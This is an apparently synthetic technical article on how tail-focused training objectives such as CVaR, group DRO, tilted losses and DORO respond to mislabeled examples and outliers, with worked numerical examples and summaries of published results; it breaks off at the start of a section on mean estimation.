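# Outlier and label-noise sensitivity of tail-focused training objectives

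## Basic concepts of tail-focused training and label noise

A tail-focused training objective gives extra weight to the examples, or groups of examples, that a machine-learning model fits worst. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples, so a model can reach a good average while failing on most cases of some rare kind. Tail-focused objectives aim to prevent that. Their uses range from algorithmic fairness and robotics to the pretraining and alignment of language models, as Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*.

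Tail-focused objectives are sensitive to errors in the data. A mislabeled example usually looks badly fitted, because a model that has learned the task predicts a different label. Such examples can be common. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, cite rates of up to 40% in human-annotated image datasets. When training concentrates on the worst-fitted examples, much of it may then go toward reproducing wrong labels.

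### Loss and average-loss training

The loss of an example measures how badly the model's prediction fits the recorded label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.11, and 1% gives about 4.6. The calculation uses the recorded label whether or not it is correct.

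Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way to train. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Every example has weight 1/n, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has 1% of the influence. Raising that group's loss by 2 costs the objective about as much as raising everyone else's by 0.02.

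*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a classifier trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) on CivilComments-WILDS, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The classifier was correct on 92.6% of test comments, but only 57.4% in the worst of 16 groups, each defined by a demographic identity that the comment mentions and by the comment's label. In the training data, mentions of certain religions or races go together with toxicity, and a model can learn to treat the mention as evidence of toxicity. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that holds for most training examples but fails for some groups, in this case harmless comments that mention a demographic identity. The gap was wider on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognize blond hair. Average accuracy was 95.6%, but accuracy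 was 47.2% for blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

The harm can also grow over time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, simulated a service that retrains on its users' data and loses users in proportion to its errors. Two groups began with equal size and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations left one slightly smaller, ERM then favored the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

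### Conditional value-at-risk

The simplest tail-focused objective is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance. It is the average loss over the worst α fraction of examples, where α is the tail fraction that the user chooses. Setting α = 1 gives back ERM. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the single largest loss. It has an equivalent formula:

CVaR_α = min over τ of { τ + E[(ℓ − τ)₊] / α }

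Here E is the average over the data, and (ℓ − τ)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds τ, or zero if it does not. The best τ is the loss threshold above which an example counts as part of the tail.

Suppose α is 0.2 and there are ten examples, eight with a loss of 0.1, one with a loss of 2 and one with a loss of 4. The worst 20% are the last two, whose losses average 3. The formula gives the same value at τ = 2. Only the loss of 4 exceeds τ, by 2, so the average excess over the ten examples is 0.2. Dividing by α gives 1, and adding τ gives 3. The formula gives 3.5 at τ = 3 and 3.4 at τ = 0, so neither is the minimum.

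The formula turns a sorting problem into an ordinary average, which gradient methods can minimize over θ and τ together. Curi, Levy and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* that it works less well on small random batches. Only about an α fraction of each batch affects the update, and the formula multiplies those examples' gradients by 1/α. Each update therefore depends on a few examples, which matters a good deal if some of them are wrong.

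### Training against a reweighting adversary

CVaR is a special case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model against the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. Curi and colleagues describe it as a game. A learner chooses θ to make the weighted loss small, while a sampler chooses the weights to make it large:

min over θ of max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The weights qᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. If the only other constraint is that no weight may exceed 1/(αn), the sampler maximizes the weighted loss by putting the maximum weight on the worst α fraction of examples and none on the rest, which gives exactly CVaR. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) presents both forms. With α = 0.01, an example in the tail counts a hundred times as much as it does under ERM.

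This way of writing CVaR also explains why minimizing it protects groups that nobody has identified. If a group makes up at least an α fraction of the data, the sampler is allowed to spread all its weight evenly over that group, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR. Lowering the CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every such group. The same argument applies to any set of examples at least that large, including a set of labeling errors.

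Other limits on the sampler give other weights. The χ² version limits the average squared deviation of the weights from uniform. It gives zero weight to examples whose loss is below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, produces the exponential tilt, in which each weight is e^(tℓᵢ) divided by the sum of such terms over all examples, and t sets how steeply weight rises with loss. This form appears in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025).

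### Known groups and two-stage upweighting

When the groups are known in advance, a simpler objective is group DRO, which minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. It requires a group label on every training example, which is expensive. For the toxicity data, someone must record every identity that each comment mentions.

Group DRO also fails when the model can fit every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that large networks drove the training loss to almost zero in all groups, which left the objective almost no loss to reduce. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy, meaning test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, was 41.1% for both ERM and group DRO. A strong penalty on large network weights, which stopped the models from fitting the training set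 perfectly, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, while ERM's was 37.8%. Tail-focused training thus tends to need a model that leaves some examples unfitted. Since networks generally fit correct labels before wrong ones, as Oh and colleagues point out, these unfitted examples also tend to include the mislabeled ones.

Two-stage upweighting does without group labels on the training set. In Just Train Twice, the method that gives Liu and colleagues' paper its title, the first stage trains an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of steps and lists the training examples that it misclassifies. The second stage trains a new model on the same data, with each listed example repeated a fixed number of times. Unlike CVaR, which recomputes its tail as training proceeds, the method fixes the list once. Liu and colleagues compared the approaches on the two datasets described above:

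| Method | Group labels in training | CivilComments, average / worst group | CelebA, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 92.6% / 57.4% | 95.6% / 47.2% |
| CVaR | No | 92.5% / 60.5% | 82.5% / 64.4% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.0% / 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% / 69.9% | 92.9% / 88.9% |

The gains are large, though on CivilComments balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO. The gains also depend on a smaller validation set that does have group labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%.

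On CivilComments, the first model's list included 96.9% of the training examples from the worst group, but those examples made up only 7.8% of the list. The rest came from other groups, and the second stage repeats every example on the list equally. This matters for label noise because a mislabeled comment that the first model classified sensibly counts as an error and goes onto the list.

### Kinds of label noise

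Label noise means wrong labels in the training set, and the noise rate ε₀ is the true share of training examples that are mislabeled or otherwise corrupted. The pattern of the errors matters as much as the rate. Under symmetric noise with K classes, every label stays correct with probability 1 − ε₀ and changes to each of the other classes with probability ε₀/(K − 1). Experimenters like this model because it is easy to simulate.

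*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies subgroup-concentrated noise, in which labels flip only within certain groups (minority groups in the paper's experiments). A low overall noise rate can hide severe damage to such a group. If 30% of the labels are wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the data, the noise rate for the whole dataset is just 0.3%. Adversarial noise is worse still, because someone who knows the data chooses which examples to corrupt and how.

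Theoretical work usually starts from a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

P_train = (1 − ε₀)P + ε₀P̃

P is the clean distribution, on which the model should do well, and P̃ is an arbitrary distribution of bad examples. Each training example comes from P with probability 1 − ε₀ and from P̃ otherwise. Symmetric label noise is a special case in which P̃ is the clean data with its labels flipped.

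Huber's contamination model is a poor fit for label noise concentrated in a subgroup. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that Huber's adversary may add bad examples but may not remove good ones. Flipping labels inside one group, however, removes correct examples from that group and not from the rest of the data. For the 1% group, Huber's formula holds only if the bad share is set to 30%, a hundred times the real noise rate. A guarantee that assumes Huber's model with a small ε₀ may therefore be of little use for the groups that tail-focused training is supposed to protect.

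A stronger model closes this gap. In the version that Li and colleagues use, an adversary inspects a clean dataset, chooses a fixed fraction of the examples, and replaces them with arbitrary ones. This covers both deliberate sabotage and errors concentrated in one group at their real rate, but it makes guarantees harder to prove.

### Two readings of a high loss

Noise-robust training treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, while tail-focused training treats it as a sign that the example has been neglected. Oh and colleagues compare the two approaches. Methods for noisy labels treat low-loss examples as clean. Co-teaching, for instance, trains two networks and selects low-loss examples for each to learn from. Methods for group robustness instead train harder on high-loss examples.

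Blanchet and colleagues trace the disagreement to timing. DRO guards against a change after training, when the model meets a different mix of cases, so it minimizes the maximum loss over the possible mixes. Robust statistics, the field that Huber's model belongs to, corrects for damage to the data before training. It makes an optimistic assumption and minimizes a minimum, looking for the model and the plausible clean version of the data that fit each other best. In the ten-example case above, DRO puts all the weight on the losses of 2 and 4 and gets 3, while a robust method that may discard two examples drops those two and gets 0.1. The terms are easy to confuse because, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Huber himself coined "distributional robustness" for methods that resist outliers.

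With the exponential tilt, the sign of t determines whether outliers have less or more influence. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by estimating the center of a cloud of points with a few outliers. At t = 0, the estimate is the ordinary mean. A negative t suppresses the outliers, and a suitable negative value brings the estimate close to the geometric median, which distant points barely move. A positive t pulls the estimate toward the outliers. To choose the sign, the user has to know whether the distant points are errors or represent real people.

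Loss alone often cannot distinguish a rare, correctly labeled example from a mislabeled one. A biased toxicity classifier might assign a 3% probability of being non-toxic to a friendly comment that mentions the writer's religion and is correctly labeled non-toxic. It might also assign a 3% probability of being toxic to a plain thank-you note that an annotator marked as toxic by accident. Both examples have a loss of about 3.5, so an objective that weights individual examples by their loss alone treats them identically, even though the first needs more weight and the second should get none.

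When Hashimoto and colleagues proposed χ² DRO to protect groups whose membership nobody had recorded, they warned that "high loss groups created by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group", and that heavy noise greatly loosens DRO's upper bound on each group's loss. They left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Three years later, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) answered yes in *DORO*, with a method that drops the most extreme losses before applying DRO to the rest.

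## Theory: how much weight a mislabeled example receives

Dropping the most extreme losses is worthwhile only if they would otherwise have a lot of influence. Each tail-focused objective uses its own rule to turn losses into weights, and a small example shows how much the rules differ.

### A calculation with ten examples

Suppose a toxicity classifier trains on ten comments. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the recorded label of each of the first eight. The ninth is the friendly comment about religion described earlier, which is rare but correctly labeled, and the classifier assigns its label a probability of 0.1. The tenth is the mislabeled thank-you note, and the classifier assigns its wrong label a probability of 0.01.

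| | Each of the eight well-fitted examples | Rare correct example | Mislabeled example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.105 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Weight under ERM | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight under CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Weight under exponential tilt, t = 1 | 0.9% | 8% | 84% |
| Weight under χ² DRO, limit set for α = 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tilt row uses the weights e^(tℓ), which *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) derives from the gradient of the tilted objective. With cross-entropy and t = 1, each weight before rescaling is one over the probability the model gives the label, which is 1.1 for each well-fitted example, 10 for the rare comment and 100 for the mislabeled one. After rescaling, the rare comment has slightly less weight than under ERM, although the objective is meant to help examples like it.

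The χ² row uses the limit that Zhai and colleagues pair with α in the DORO paper. This limit is wide enough to cover every group that makes up at least an α fraction of the data. With only ten examples, it also allows the sampler to put all the weight on a single example, so the mislabeled example receives all of it because it has the highest loss.

CVaR is less extreme because it caps each weight at 1/(αn). If the probability of the wrong label fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the tilt would give the mislabeled example 98% of the weight, while CVaR would still give it 50%. If a fraction ε₀ of the examples is mislabeled and these have the highest losses, they receive a share ε₀/α of CVaR's training weight, and all of it once ε₀ reaches α. With 2% label noise and α = 0.05, that share is 40%.

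An example's pull on the model is its weight times the size of its gradient. For cross-entropy with two classes, the gradient with respect to the model's output score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. That is 0.1 for a well-fitted example, 0.9 for the rare one and 0.99 for the mislabeled one. The mislabeled comment therefore accounts for 37% of the total pull under ERM, 52% under CVaR and 91% under the tilt. Label noise affects ERM too, but CVaR and the tilt increase the effect by giving the mislabeled comment more weight.

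### The influence of one bad example on a CVaR model

The same question has a general answer for CVaR. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derive its influence function, a tool from robust statistics that measures how fast a solution moves when copies of a single example z replace a tiny share ε₀ of the data:

P_ε₀ = (1 − ε₀)P + ε₀Δ_z

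Here Δ_z is a distribution that always returns z. CVaR training chooses the model parameters θ and the loss threshold τ together, so both can move. Their rate of change at ε₀ = 0 is

−J⁻¹ g(z), where g(z) = ( (1/α) · ∇ℓ(z) · 1{ℓ(z) > τ} , 1 − (1/α) · 1{ℓ(z) > τ} )

The first entry of g concerns the model and the second concerns the threshold. The terms work as follows:

- The indicator 1{ℓ(z) > τ} equals one if z is in the tail and zero otherwise. A well-fitted example has no direct pull on the model, though it does lower the threshold slightly.
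- The gradient ∇ℓ(z) gives the direction and strength of the pull. With a linear model and logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), its size levels off as the fit gets worse. With squared error it keeps growing, so a wildly wrong target pulls much harder than a slightly wrong one.
- The factor 1/α multiplies that pull. ERM's influence function has the same form without it. At α = 0.05 the factor is 20.
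- The matrix J contains the second derivatives of the CVaR objective, and so measures how sharply the objective curves around its minimum. Where the curve is shallow, the same pull moves the solution further. J has a 1/α of its own, but that only turns a sum over the tail into an average, so it does not cancel the factor in g.

The formula requires a smooth loss, an isolated solution and an invertible J, but it does not require heavy-tailed losses. Large neural networks usually have many equally good solutions, so for them the formula gives a rough scale rather than an exact prediction.

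### Few losses near the threshold

The second entry of g describes how a mislabeled example that enters the tail raises the threshold and pushes out a borderline example. With the model held fixed, the threshold τ rises at the rate (1 − α)/f(τ), where f(τ) is the density of losses at the threshold. If α is 0.05 and 1% of the data turns into extreme outliers, τ rises by about 0.1 when the density is 0.1 per unit of loss, and by nearly 1 when the density is 0.01.

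Mulumudi and colleagues prove that when the density is zero, an arbitrarily small change in the data can move the threshold by a fixed amount. For example, suppose 49 of 1,000 examples have a loss of 3 and the rest have a loss of 0.1. With α = 0.05, the tail holds 50 examples, so the threshold is 0.1. If two more examples move to a loss of 3, the threshold jumps to 3, while the CVaR rises only from 2.94 to 3.

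Mulumudi and colleagues prove that when the density near the threshold vanishes, the threshold's sensitivity becomes unlimited and their guaranteed minimum for the model's robustness falls to zero. They conclude that the model also loses its robustness, but this does not quite follow, because a model can be stable even when the guaranteed minimum is zero. The example suggests this, since 49 of the 50 examples in the tail are the same before and after the jump. The jump is more of a practical problem for algorithms that adjust τ by small gradient steps, since τ then lags behind.

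### How far contamination can move the CVaR

Influence functions describe tiny amounts of contamination. For larger amounts, Mulumudi and colleagues bound the difference between the CVaR on clean data P and on contaminated data Q, for all models at once:

|CVaR_α(Q) − CVaR_α(P)| ≤ (C/α) · d^(λ/(1+λ)), with C = (2M)^(1/(1+λ)) · (1 + 1/λ)

The distance d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. If a share ε₀ of the data is corrupted, d is at most ε₀. M and λ describe the tail of the losses. For some λ between 0 and 1, the average of ℓ^(1+λ) must be at most M on both the clean and the contaminated data. Losses are heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough that higher moments are infinite, and a smaller λ allows a heavier tail.

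The exponent on the noise rate strongly affects the bound. If λ is close to 1, which roughly means the losses have finite variance, the bound grows with the square root of the noise rate, so 1% contamination contributes a factor of 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the bound grows with the cube root, and the same contamination contributes a factor of 0.22.

The proof splits the losses at a cutoff T. Below T, contamination can shift the average by at most T·d. Above T, the moment condition limits how much loss there can be. The best choice of T balances the two parts.

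The dependence on d and α cannot be improved. Suppose every clean loss is zero, and 1% of the examples are then corrupted so that each has a loss of 10. With α = 0.05, these errors fill a fifth of the tail and raise the CVaR to 2. The average loss rises only to 0.1, a twentieth as much.

Bounding the loss removes the worst of this sensitivity. If no loss can exceed B, the cutoff is unnecessary and the bound becomes B·ε₀/α, which is proportional to the noise rate. Cross-entropy is bounded if the software keeps probabilities above some minimum, and a minimum of 0.01 gives B ≈ 4.6. The factor 1/α remains, however. Once ε₀ reaches α, mislabeled examples can fill the whole tail, and the bound no longer adds any information because it equals B, the maximum loss already assumed.

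The moment condition on Q also matters because without it a single corrupted example could have an arbitrarily large loss. Mulumudi and colleagues handle that case with a robust estimator. The next section discusses methods of this kind.

### One observation that changes the chosen model

When losses are heavy-tailed, even the choice between two models can depend on a single example. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which model A has lower CVaR than model B on the full population, by a margin that does not shrink as the sample grows. Most losses are zero, and the rest follow a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite p-th moment but no higher one, for some p between 1 and 2. B's loss is slightly higher than A's on every example with a nonzero loss, except for extreme examples where A's loss is between n and 2n, for a sample of size n. On those examples, B's loss is lower by a fixed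 fraction of n.

Most samples contain no example from that band, and CVaR training correctly selects A. If a sample contains exactly one, B's reduction in loss on it, divided by αn, outweighs B's small disadvantage everywhere else, and training selects B. Replacing that example with an ordinary one makes training select A again. The probability of drawing such a sample is at least a constant times n^(1−p)/(log n)². This bound shrinks slowly. At p = 1.5, a hundred times more data reduces the factor n^(1−p) only to a tenth of its value.

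The construction does not support the paper's claim that this is a weakness of CVaR that ordinary training does not share. So many of the losses are zero that each model's CVaR is its average loss divided by α. ERM would therefore rank the two models identically, and the same example would change which one it selects. The result does show the danger of heavy-tailed losses, but it is a worst case because model B's losses depend on the sample size.

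If losses are bounded by B, replacing one example changes a model's CVaR by at most B/(αn). For B = 5, α = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.01, which can reverse the ranking of two models only if their CVaRs are nearly equal. A hundred mislabeled examples can shift the CVaR by 1, and so can a single one when the CVaR is computed on a random batch of 100. For classifiers with bounded losses, the overall noise rate and small batches are therefore the larger concerns.

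### A noisy group under group DRO

Group DRO averages losses within each group, so a single wrong label has little effect on it, but many wrong labels in one group can make it ignore the others. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, demonstrated this with a linear classifier and three synthetic groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. In every group, the correct label was positive when two features added up to more than zero. They then flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group, and Group DRO gave no weight to the other two, including the small one.

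The reason is that the noisy group's average loss cannot fall below about 0.50. A linear model cannot memorize scattered wrong labels, so even if it learns the correct rule perfectly, the best it can do in that group is assign a probability of 80% to the label the rule predicts. The clean groups' losses can fall well below 0.50. Once they do, the noisy group has the highest loss for the rest of training, however long it continues.

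The usual algorithm for group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, compounds the effect. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by e^(νL), where L is the group's current loss and ν is a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With ν = 0.01 and a steady gap of 0.3 between two groups' losses, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of about three million in 5,000 steps.

Piratla and colleagues compared group DRO with their own method, which favors the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss across all groups. On clean test data, the worst group's loss was 0.35 with group DRO and 0.25 with their method. The learned parameters also varied much more between runs with group DRO (variance 1.88) than with their method (0.32). They did not include ordinary training (ERM), so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how much worse group DRO is than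 ERM.

The damage was fairly mild because the noisy group followed the same rule as the others and was large enough for the model to learn that rule from it. If the noise were concentrated in a small group, group DRO would have fewer correct labels to learn from. It would still give heavy weight to the group that needs protection, as designed, but much of that weight would go to mislabeled examples.

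### Random label noise and boosting

Researchers were concerned about this sensitivity before DRO was used for neural networks. Boosting builds a classifier as a sum of simple rules, fitting each new rule mainly to the examples that the current sum handles badly. AdaBoost, the best-known version, weights each example by e^(−m), where the margin m is the classifier's score for the recorded label, positive if the classifier agrees with that label and negative if it disagrees. These are the weights of an exponential tilt with t = 1 when the loss is −m.

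Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that for any such booster and any noise rate above zero and below one half, there is a simple dataset that the booster learns perfectly without noise but on which it does no better than random guessing when labels are randomly flipped at that rate. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total weight of the rules prevents this.

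The theorem covers smooth, convex losses that never increase with the margin and approach zero as the margin grows. AdaBoost's exponential loss and the logistic loss qualify, but the hinge loss does not because it has a kink. Since the logistic loss is a standard choice for ordinary training, the theorem also applies to ERM with a linear model.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) describes the dataset, which has four examples in a plane, all with positive labels: one at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts a positive label if the score is above zero. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 classifies all four examples correctly.

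The training set simulates label noise by combining N correct copies of the data with one copy in which every label is flipped. A large w₁ now incurs a high loss because it produces a confident error on the flipped example at (1, 0). The three points near the origin need large weights to reach a useful score, and only w₂ is still free to grow. Increasing w₂ lowers the loss on the point at (γ, 5γ) by more than it raises the loss on the two at (γ, −γ). The best w₂ is therefore much larger than w₁, and the classifier gets those two points wrong, which is half the data. The same failure occurs at a lower noise rate if γ is made smaller.

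Mansour and colleagues attribute the failure to the linear model. When they used decision trees with the same kind of loss and the same boosting procedure, they obtained the best possible predictor at any noise rate below one half. A tree can treat each location separately, so the N correct labels there outweigh the flipped one. But this remedy depends on repeated inputs. In most real datasets an example appears only once, so if its label is wrong, there are no correct labels for the same input to outweigh it.

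A different remedy is to stop giving badly fitted examples any extra pull. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, has the same slope at every margin, and random label flips do not change which classifier minimizes it when the length of the weight vector is capped. But in *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) found a clean dataset that a straight line can separate, yet training with this loss misclassifies half the examples. Two kinds of examples with large feature values dominate the average, and without the extra pull that makes other losses vulnerable to wrong labels, nothing directs training toward correcting the misclassified half.

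### Networks that fit every label

All of these effects require some examples to keep a high loss. A large network that fits the entire training set, including the wrong labels, has no high-loss examples left, as happened with group DRO on CelebA. In the ten-example case, if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to every recorded label, the tilt gives each example about 10% of the weight. CVaR still selects the two worst examples, but their losses are at most about 0.01.

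In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) consider any method that assigns weights to examples during training and minimizes the weighted loss, which includes CVaR, group DRO and ERM. For a linear model with more parameters than examples, squared loss, and linearly independent inputs (none is a weighted sum of the others), they prove that the final model does not depend on the weights if training drives the loss to zero.

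Each gradient step adds some combination of the n input vectors to the parameters, so the parameters can move only within an n-dimensional space. Exactly one point in that space fits all n labels, so the example weights affect the path and speed of training but not the final parameters.

In an experiment to check this, ERM, group DRO and a method with fixed group weights all reached the same parameters when trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With squared loss, the result extends approximately to very wide neural networks.

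With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but for linear models their direction still converges to the same classifier, provided that no example's weight goes to zero. CVaR violates this condition because it gives zero weight to every example outside the tail, so the theorem for classification does not strictly cover it.

Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues mostly agree with the theory. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for group DRO when both had fitted nearly all the training data. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, even though both had fitted every training label. So reweighting can affect practical networks in ways the theory does not predict.

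When a network fits noisy training labels perfectly, tail-focused training has neither its usual benefit nor its extra harm. The network has still learned the wrong labels, as it would have under ERM.

Regularization restores the differences between the methods only if it is strong enough to reduce the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues show that if a regularized wide network still reaches a training loss below some small δ, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most O(√δ). In the six-image test, a weak penalty on the parameters made no difference, while one a hundred times stronger kept the training loss above zero and led the three methods to different models.

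Stopping training early has a similar effect. It raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.0% for ERM, and to 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 25.0% for ERM. On CelebA, the early-stopped group DRO model still misclassified about 15% of the training examples in its worst group, so mislabeled examples could again receive extra weight.

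## Theory: objectives that ignore the most extreme losses

If mislabeled examples have the highest losses, a simple remedy is to skip the highest-loss examples and train on those ranked just below them. Zhai and colleagues' DORO and several other methods use versions of this idea. Most of them still judge an example by its loss alone, which limits how well they can protect against mislabeled examples.

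### The DORO risk

DORO starts from Huber's contamination model, and the user picks a trim fraction ε. The DORO risk of a model θ is the smallest DRO risk obtainable by discarding an ε share of the training data:

R_ε(θ) = min over P′ of { R_DRO(θ; P′) : P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εP̃′ for some P̃′ }

P′ is the remaining data, P̃′ is the discarded data, and R_DRO is an ordinary DRO risk such as CVaR. The definition combines the optimistic minimum of robust statistics with the pessimistic maximum of DRO.

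The minimum has a simple solution. Lowering a loss never raises a DRO risk, so the best choice is to discard the ε share with the highest losses. For CVaR this gives

CVaR_{α,ε} = min over τ of { τ + E[(ℓ − τ)₊ | ℓ is not in the top ε] / α }

The result is the average of a band of losses. Trimming leaves a share 1 − ε of the data, and CVaR averages the worst α of that remainder, which is α(1 − ε) of the original data. If the losses are ranked from highest to lowest, the band runs from the fraction ε to ε + α(1 − ε). With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it starts just below the top 1% of losses and ends at the top 5.95%.

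With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, DORO drops the mislabeled thank-you note from the ten-example table. The worst 20% of the remaining nine examples is 1.8 examples, and the rare comment counts as one of them, so it gets 1/1.8, or 56%, of the weight. The eight well-fitted comments share the other 44%. The χ² version gives all the weight to the rare comment, just as plain χ² DRO gave all the weight to the mislabeled one.

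Suppose the two losses are swapped, so that the classifier assigns a probability of 0.01 to the rare comment's correct label and 0.1 to the thank-you note's wrong label. DORO then drops the rare comment and gives the mislabeled note 56% of the weight, because it uses only the ranking of the losses.

The user also has to guess ε, because the true noise rate ε₀ is unknown. A value that is too low leaves errors in the band. If the mislabeled examples have the highest losses, they make up (ε₀ − ε) / (α(1 − ε)) of the band. In the earlier case of 2% label noise and α = 0.05, mislabeled examples received 40% of the weight under plain CVaR. Setting ε = 0.01 cuts that to 20%, and ε = 0.02 removes it. A value that is too high discards the hardest clean examples as well, though it is still consistent with Huber's model, since some clean examples can count as part of the discarded share. At ε = 0.05,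 DORO would drop all the errors along with the hardest 3% of the correctly labeled data.

### The training algorithm

Zhai and colleagues apply the trim separately to each random batch:

1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses from highest to lowest.
3. Drop the first εn of them, rounded down to a whole number.
4. Find the threshold τ that minimizes the DRO formula on the remaining losses. They use Brent's method, a standard numerical search over one variable.
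5. Hold τ fixed and take one gradient step on the model parameters θ.

DORO can use an example again after dropping it, because the example's loss may rank lower once the model has improved. Iterative trimming, an older approach, trains a model, deletes the examples that the model fits worst and retrains from scratch. DORO avoids this retraining and also works on streaming data.

Trimming each batch separately causes problems that don't appear in the formula for the risk. With ε = 0.01, rounding down means that DORO drops no examples from a batch of fewer than 100, so it becomes plain DRO. It drops exactly one example from a batch of 100. If 1% of labels are wrong, about 37% of such batches contain no wrong label, so DORO drops a correctly labeled example. Another 26% contain two or more, so at least one stays in.

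There is also no proof that the algorithm finds the minimum. Trimming makes the objective nonconvex even when every individual loss is convex, because the set of dropped examples changes with θ. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the DORO risk is generally difficult for neural networks. They modeled their algorithm on an iterative trimming method that has convergence proofs for a few simple problems. In their 2025 paper on contaminated data, Li and colleagues call DORO a heuristic because it has no convergence guarantee and no bound on its running time. This is fair, but most training of deep networks also lacks such guarantees.

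### Guarantees for the exact minimizer

The theorems in the DORO paper concern a model θ̂ that minimizes the DORO risk exactly. Theorem 5 compares its CVaR on clean data with the best that any model could achieve there. For losses that are never negative, and ε at least as large as ε₀, the proof gives

CVaR_α(θ̂; P) − min over θ of CVaR_α(θ; P) ≤ (2k/(2k − 1)) · (σ/α) · (ε/(1 − ε))^(1 − 1/(2k))

Here σ measures the size of the model's losses on clean data as the 2k-th root of the average of ℓ^(2k), which is the root mean square when k = 1. A larger k requires thinner tails and gives a better rate. For χ² DRO, the excess grows faster with contamination, in proportion to ε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)), and the theorem requires k > 1.

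| Condition on the clean losses | CVaR-DORO rate | Value at ε = 1% | χ²-DORO rate | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite second moment (k = 1) | ε^(1/2) | 0.10 | No guarantee | – |
| Finite fourth moment (k = 2) | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Limit of large k | ε | 0.01 | ε^(1/2) | 0.10 |

χ² DRO does worse because its formula involves the average squared excess over the threshold, and a few large losses affect squares more than they affect plain averages.

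The proof for CVaR compares the DORO risk with the clean CVaR in both directions. The clean distribution P is one of the permitted remainders, so a model's DORO risk is never higher than its clean CVaR. In the other direction, the total variation distance between P and any permitted remainder P′ is at most ε/(1 − ε), so the moment condition limits how far the clean CVaR can exceed the CVaR on P′.

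Unlike Mulumudi and colleagues' bound for plain CVaR, this argument needs no condition on the bad examples, because the objective discards any that have an enormous loss.

The constants can be large enough to make the bound useless. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and losses with a root mean square of 1, the bound on the excess CVaR is 4.0, but the root mean square condition already limits any model's CVaR to 1/√α, about 4.5. With k = 2 and σ = 1, the bound falls to 0.85 and the maximum CVaR to 2.1, so the bound is somewhat informative.

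Theorem 6 states that the rates are the best possible under these assumptions. For each k, there is a pair of clean and contaminated distributions on which every learning method given only the contaminated data incurs an excess of the same order. A better rate therefore requires an assumption beyond a moment condition on the losses.

### A failure in mean estimation

Li and colleagues apply DORO to a simple problem, estimating the center of a cloud of points. The loss is the squared distance from the estimate to a point, and α = 1, so the objective does not emphasize the tail. DORO then minimizes the average squared distance from the estimate to the nearest fraction 1 − ε of the points.

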